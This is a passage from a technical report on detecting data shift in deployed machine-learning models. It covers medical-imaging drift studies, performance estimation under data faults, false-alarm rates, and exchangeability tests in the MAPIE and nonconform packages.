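|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right. When it was wrong, the method did worse than simply assuming that performance had not changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old data with known labels. If the software has lost the listening records of half the subscribers, they set the records of a random half of the reference subscribers to zero. They then weight the reference subscribers to resemble the current ones, using only features that the fault didn't affect, and measure the model's performance on this data. To estimate how much a repair would help, they run the model again with the same weights but without the fault.

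They tested this on real datasets with simulated faults. With missing values in the subscriber data, the combined method's average error in estimating the F1 score was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. Across twelve other datasets, the errors were 0.026, 0.040 and 0.048. The combined method was usually the most accurate, but for loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

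Estimates of a repair's benefit were more accurate with the population weights than without them for every dataset, type of fault and performance measure. In a 12-week simulation with five faults, a failure in week 6 affected many subscriber profiles but had little effect on the model, so repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, correcting an error in monetary units would have helped far more than any other repair. The combined method identified this, but without the population weights it estimated that the correction would be slightly harmful.

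The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. This fall was already in the original data, and Leest and colleagues could not establish its cause. The weights can reproduce only changes that show up in the unaffected features, and they rely on the relation between those features and everything else, including the labels, staying the same. In the main experiments, Leest and colleagues also assumed that engineers had identified every fault. With four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as more of them went unidentified.

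## How have the detectors performed on real data and in deployed systems?

Researchers most often test shift detectors by simulating a shift in real data, as "Failing Loudly" did with noise and rotations. They know what changed, so they can measure detection and false-alarm rates, but they also choose the shift and its size. A retrospective study replays old records from a period when the data really changed. It can show whether a detector would have caught the change and how late, but usually for a single event. Only monitoring a live system shows how much work it takes to investigate alarms and whether anyone acts on them in time.

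### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) combined a retrospective study with simulations, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A neural network predicted which of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, each X-ray showed. They ran the MMD test on the 512 numbers an autoencoder produced for each image, on the network's 14 outputs, and on both together.

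To study the pandemic, Kore and colleagues repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The combined version detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Some delay was unavoidable because the test needs 500 X-rays from the new period before it can run. Fewer patients came to hospital early in the pandemic, so they had to lengthen some periods to collect enough X-rays.

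The network's average AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients with a finding above those without it, hardly changed during the first wave. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect data drift, though the same result could mean that the alarm was unnecessary if only accuracy matters. The AUC covers only the 14 original findings, which don't include COVID-19, and the "true" labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, so the stable AUC doesn't show that the network was safe to use on COVID-19 patients. The shift was also obvious to radiologists, so the study doesn't show that the test can find a change nobody knows about.

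In the simulations, they compared 4,000 reference X-rays with 4,000 new ones, and replaced between 5% and 50% of the new sample with patients from a single group. A 5% replacement with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, but it took 30% with patients over 65. The design explains part of this gap. If the group already makes up a share $\pi$ of patients and the replacement share is $w$, then

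$$P^{(2)} - P^{(1)} = w\,(1 - \pi)\,(G - R),$$

where $G$ is the distribution of images within the group and $R$ the distribution among everyone else. Young adults make up 6% of patients, so replacing 5% gives a factor of 0.047. People over 65 make up 62%, so the same replacement gives only 0.019. Their factor at 30% is 0.114, more than twice the 0.047 that was enough for young adults, so their X-rays must also differ less from everyone else's in the features the test uses. Rarity can't explain all the results, because the test detected inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than outpatients (19%).

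A 30% replacement raises the share of patients over 65 from 62% to 73%. A simple comparison of recorded ages would detect this difference of about eleven standard errors. A hospital should directly test the attributes it records and use the image test for changes it doesn't record.

Sample size mattered as much as the type of shift. When the share of men rose, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 X-rays, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once men had replaced 40% of the sample. The hospital group took about 130 suitable X-rays a day, so it would need a month to collect 4,000, while a clinic that takes 20 a day would need more than six months.

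Kore and colleagues also give a reason to monitor inputs even when a hospital regularly checks accuracy, because those checks can miss the effect of a change in the patient mix. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are men, so it checks the model on 90 men and 10 women each month, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The hospital will measure an error rate of 9.2% on average. If the proportions of patients reverse but the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, it will still measure 9.2% on average, while the true rate is 18.8%.

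### Retinal images and post-market surveillance

Manufacturers of medical software in the European Union have to monitor their products after sale. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested whether shift detectors could help. They used 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California and trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

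They simulated each shift by drawing the new sample entirely from one subgroup, such as women or lower-quality images. They compared three tests at the 5% level: a classifier two-sample test, an MMD test with a learned kernel, and KS tests on the grading network's predictions. The table shows detection rates for the first two after training on 1,000 images from each distribution.

| New sample contains only | Test | 10 test images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
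|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Learned kernel | 11% | 26% | 40% | 100% |
| Images of lower quality | Classifier | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| | Learned kernel | 8% | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| One ethnic group (average) | Classifier | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| | Learned kernel | 11% | 34% | 35% | 100% |
| Women | Classifier | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
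| | Learned kernel | 8% | 9% | 12% | 18% |

The classifier did best overall, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that learned kernels do better. Koch and colleagues suspect that the classifier did better because researchers know more about training classifiers. The learned kernel's memory needs also limited it to smaller images, but this doesn't explain most of the gap, since the classifier usually still did better on images of the same size. The choice of network mattered a great deal. With 500 test images, replacing the classifier's network with a shallow one reduced its detection rate for lower-quality images from 100% to 18%.

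These tests need more new data than the column headings show, because the headings leave out the 1,000 new images used for training. The KS tests need no such training and detected the patients with other eye diseases every time with 100 new images, so they could have detected this shift much earlier. They had less power for most other shifts.

With samples of this size, no test detected the shift to images from women only. The classifier needed 30,000 training images from each distribution to reach 79%. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal image either. Missing this shift would have done little harm, because the network's sensitivity (the share of patients needing referral that it identified) was 66% for both sexes.

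Patients with other eye diseases were the most easily detected subgroup. Grading accuracy was 84% for these patients, compared with 87% for the rest, but sensitivity was higher, at 82% against 58%. Whether this shift is harmful depends on whether accuracy or sensitivity matters more to the clinic. Sensitivity varied more between ethnic groups, from 50% to 79%, although the lowest figure comes from a group with only 261 test images.

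### Alarms that have nothing to do with the predictions

A detector can raise an alarm over a change that can't affect the model's predictions at all. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed such changes for two chest X-ray networks. Each network turns an image into a vector $h$ of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer computes the outputs

$$z = Wh + b.$$

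There are only 18 outputs, so $Wv = 0$ for many directions $v$. Adding such a $v$ to $h$ changes $h$ but leaves every output the same.

They shifted the vectors of 2,000 images in one of these directions, at three strengths for each network. An MMD test on the vectors, reduced to 64 principal components, rejected the null hypothesis in all six cases, while a test on the five outputs they studied never did. The first test correctly detected a change in the distribution, but no user of the networks could have noticed it.

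They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness, and compared 200 ordinary images with 200 altered ones. Across both networks, the test on the vectors detected 97% of the changes, and the test on the outputs detected 52%. On each network, each test raised one or two false alarms in 30 trials with unaltered images.

The vectors had a higher detection rate but predicted harm less accurately. Badea and colleagues measured harm by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true outcome (0 or 1). They used each signal to predict this rise for kinds of alteration that weren't used to fit the prediction rule. Predictions based on the average change in the predicted probabilities had a mean error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average rise. Predictions based on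 the vectors were no better than always guessing the average.

The ranking reversed when they measured harm by the fall in AUC. The MMD on the vectors gave the best predictions, and the average change in probabilities did worse than guessing. The two measures of harm can differ because adding the same amount to every image's output makes the probabilities less accurate without changing how the network ranks the patients. An analyst therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing what to monitor.

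The test on the vectors can also miss changes that matter. Badea and colleagues raised all the outputs of two further networks by a constant. The test on the outputs detected the four larger changes, which worsened the Brier score, while the test on the vectors detected none.

The alterations were artificial, so it is unknown how often they occur in hospitals. Badea and colleagues had set a minimum AUC of 0.75 in advance, but they kept the first two networks despite AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and disclosed this. In the two further networks, which had AUCs of about 0.77, the vectors could again change while the predictions stayed the same.

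### Detection and running time in aerial images

A drone needs a detector that is both fast and sensitive. In the study of aerial photographs described earlier, Almansour and Tonguz also measured the running times of the software libraries Alibi-Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD. The first two compare a group of 16, 32 or 64 images with a reference sample, and the third scores each image separately.

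Scoring one image took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds. The scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77, and the slowest method had the highest AUC.

Groups work better than single images because they combine weak evidence from each image. If the scores are independent and normal with equal spread, an AUC of 0.77 means that unfamiliar images score about one standard deviation higher on average than familiar ones. The average score of 16 unfamiliar images would then exceed that of 16 familiar images more than 99% of the time. This assumes that all 16 images in the unfamiliar group come from the new distribution, as they did in the study.

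Running time depended on the software as well as the statistical method. The same KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML. Alibi-Detect's MMD test needs far more arithmetic than its KS test but ran faster because it used the graphics processor. The timings exclude collecting a group of images and extracting their features. A drone that takes one photograph per second needs 16 seconds to fill the smallest group. The tests ran on a server graphics card, so the times on a drone's own computer could be quite different.

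The photographs that lowered the accuracy of the network mentioned earlier by 14 percentage points lowered that of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, by only 7. The same alarm can therefore accompany different losses of accuracy in different models.

### Thresholds, false alarms and negative results

The medical studies all set a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, and none limits false alarms over a period of monitoring. A hospital that runs one such test a month for five years would get three false alarms on average if the data never shifted. Koch and colleagues found a false-alarm rate close to 5% on data without a shift, but they expect that a surveillance system may need a different threshold.

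The studies do not report how often an alarm coincided with a loss of performance over months of ordinary use. They report detection and performance for shifts the researchers had already selected, so the results are little help in estimating what share of real alarms would be worth investigating. That share depends on how common harmful shifts are. For example, suppose a harmful shift occurs in one month out of 50, the detector finds it 80% of the time, and harmless shifts or chance cause an alarm in 10% of the other months. Only about 14% of alarms would then be due to harmful shifts.

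The medical studies do report failures, including the undetected change in patients' sex. Badea and colleagues also tried to predict each image's error with a second model, but it explained less than a tenth of the variation in error. They warn that this result is not a fair test of the approach because their model was weak.

### Exchangeability tests in MAPIE

Analysts can now run many of the tests described in earlier sections without programming them. MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing* describes how to use them in MAPIE, a Python package for conformal prediction. For a finished dataset, the package uses a model to turn each labelled observation into a conformity score, and by default runs six tests on the scores:

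- One permutation test uses the largest difference between the average scores on the two sides of a split, with 1,000 shuffles.
- Three versions of this test can stop shuffling early. They bet on how the original order compares with each new shuffle. In the simplest, the capital reaches 20 if the original statistic is larger than those of the first 19 shuffles, and falls to zero at the first shuffle that equals or beats it.
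- Two conformal test martingales use the Simple Jumper and a "plug-in" rule, which learns its bets from past p-values.

MAPIE's *Exchangeability testing on a fixed dataset* applies all six tests to simulated data with an abrupt change halfway through. Five reject exchangeability. The Simple Jumper does not, because the change produces both very low and very high p-values. Hallberg Szabadváry's curved bets address this weakness.

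The documentation therefore recommends using several tests. But the package runs each test at the 5% level, so an analyst who acts on any rejection could have a false-alarm rate of up to 30%. The actual rate should be lower, because the tests use the same scores and four of them share a statistic. A Bonferroni correction would keep the rate at or below 5%.

The MAPIE documentation also warns users not to shuffle the data before testing. It cautions that the result "True", which the software returns when a martingale has not rejected exchangeability, means only "no rejection so far". The worked example contradicts this by concluding that the dataset "is exchangeable" after all six tests return "True".

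For data that arrive one at a time, the package runs the same two martingales. It rejects when the capital exceeds 20 and gives no decision until it has seen 100 observations. MAPIE computes the p-value of a new score $s$ from $n$ earlier ones as

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i > s\} + U\,\#\{i : s_i = s\}}{n+1},$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This differs slightly from the definition used earlier, in which the random number also multiplies the 1 that stands for the new score. Without ties, the second p-value is therefore always 0.5 or 1, and its average is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The average falls to 0.505 after 100 observations. Until then, bets on large p-values are slightly favourable even when the data are exchangeable, so Ville's inequality doesn't exactly guarantee the stated false-alarm rate for the Simple Jumper.

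The package also includes the risk tracking of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with a default tolerance of 5 percentage points. It computes the upper bound on the original risk with Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple but cautious. If a model gets 10% of 1,000 reference cases wrong, the upper bound is about 14.3%, and the package raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the new risk exceeds 19.3%. With 10,000 reference cases, this threshold falls to 16.4%. MAPIE's *Exchangeability Tests* notes that users can supply the labels later and for only some cases, for example by labelling a sample each month. *WATCH* argues that risk tracking tends to need more computation or data than conformal martingales, or to be slower. But martingales can raise alarms for harmless shifts.

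### Martingales in nonconform

The Python package nonconform looks for unusual observations and doesn't need their labels. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe how it turns anomaly scores into conformal p-values. It can then bet on those p-values with the Simple Jumper or with a power martingale, which multiplies the capital by

$$\epsilon\,p^{\epsilon - 1}.$$

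With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and any p-value above 0.25 reduces it. A third option averages several power martingales with different values of $\epsilon$.

The package also computes CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics and a restarted martingale like those described earlier. In this martingale, the bettor who joins at observation $t$ receives a share $1/(t(t+1))$ of the initial capital. At 5% growth per observation, a bettor who joins at observation 1,000 needs about 280 observations to grow this share to the full initial capital.

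Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate the package on 2,000 observations from a public space shuttle dataset. After the first 1,000 observations, the share of anomalies rises steadily from 0% to 100%. They use an alarm threshold of 1,000, which would limit the probability of a false alarm to 0.1% if the p-values met the theorem's conditions. They call the results illustrative because the p-values don't meet these conditions.

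Comparing every new observation with the same fixed calibration set can cause false alarms. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, later p-values will keep being too small, and a betting martingale's capital can keep growing without any shift. nonconform's *Exchangeability Martingales* therefore advises users to treat such alarms as monitoring signals unless they can justify the p-values separately. Its example uses 60 calibration observations. By a rough calculation, about one in five calibration sets of that size is unrepresentative enough for the Simple Jumper's capital to grow without limit. A larger calibration set reduces this risk, and comparing each new score with all earlier scores, as MAPIE does, avoids it.

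The guide also warns that strong dependence over time can make the p-values invalid, and that the alarm thresholds don't control errors across many streams. Alarms are off by default in nonconform, and the guide tells users to treat them as evidence, not as automatic decisions to retrain.

### From stored data to live monitoring

The medical studies above all used stored images. Koch and colleagues recommend trying their tests on past shifts that a deployed medical product encountered, before a manufacturer relies on the tests in practice. They propose that an alarm should start an investigation of the cause and the possible effect on performance, and that the manufacturer should take corrective action only if the investigation shows that it is needed.

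Hospitals could also use control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) explains how a hospital can plot a summary of the data or the model's performance over time and investigate when it leaves its normal range. Statisticians set the limits so that the chart detects important changes quickly while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate. Investigating an alarm may require the model's developers, doctors, IT staff and statisticians, so running a detector can be expensive even if the detector itself is free.

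Some radiology researchers have begun to monitor data and models. Badea and colleagues cite one study that used control charts to look for unfamiliar images and another that used several monitors to assess a brain-haemorrhage detector in real time.

In a live study, if a hospital repairs its model after an alarm, it doesn't learn how much worse the model would have become. To find out, the hospital could keep an unrepaired copy running on the same patients, without using the copy's predictions for treatment, and compare both models' predictions with the true diagnoses.
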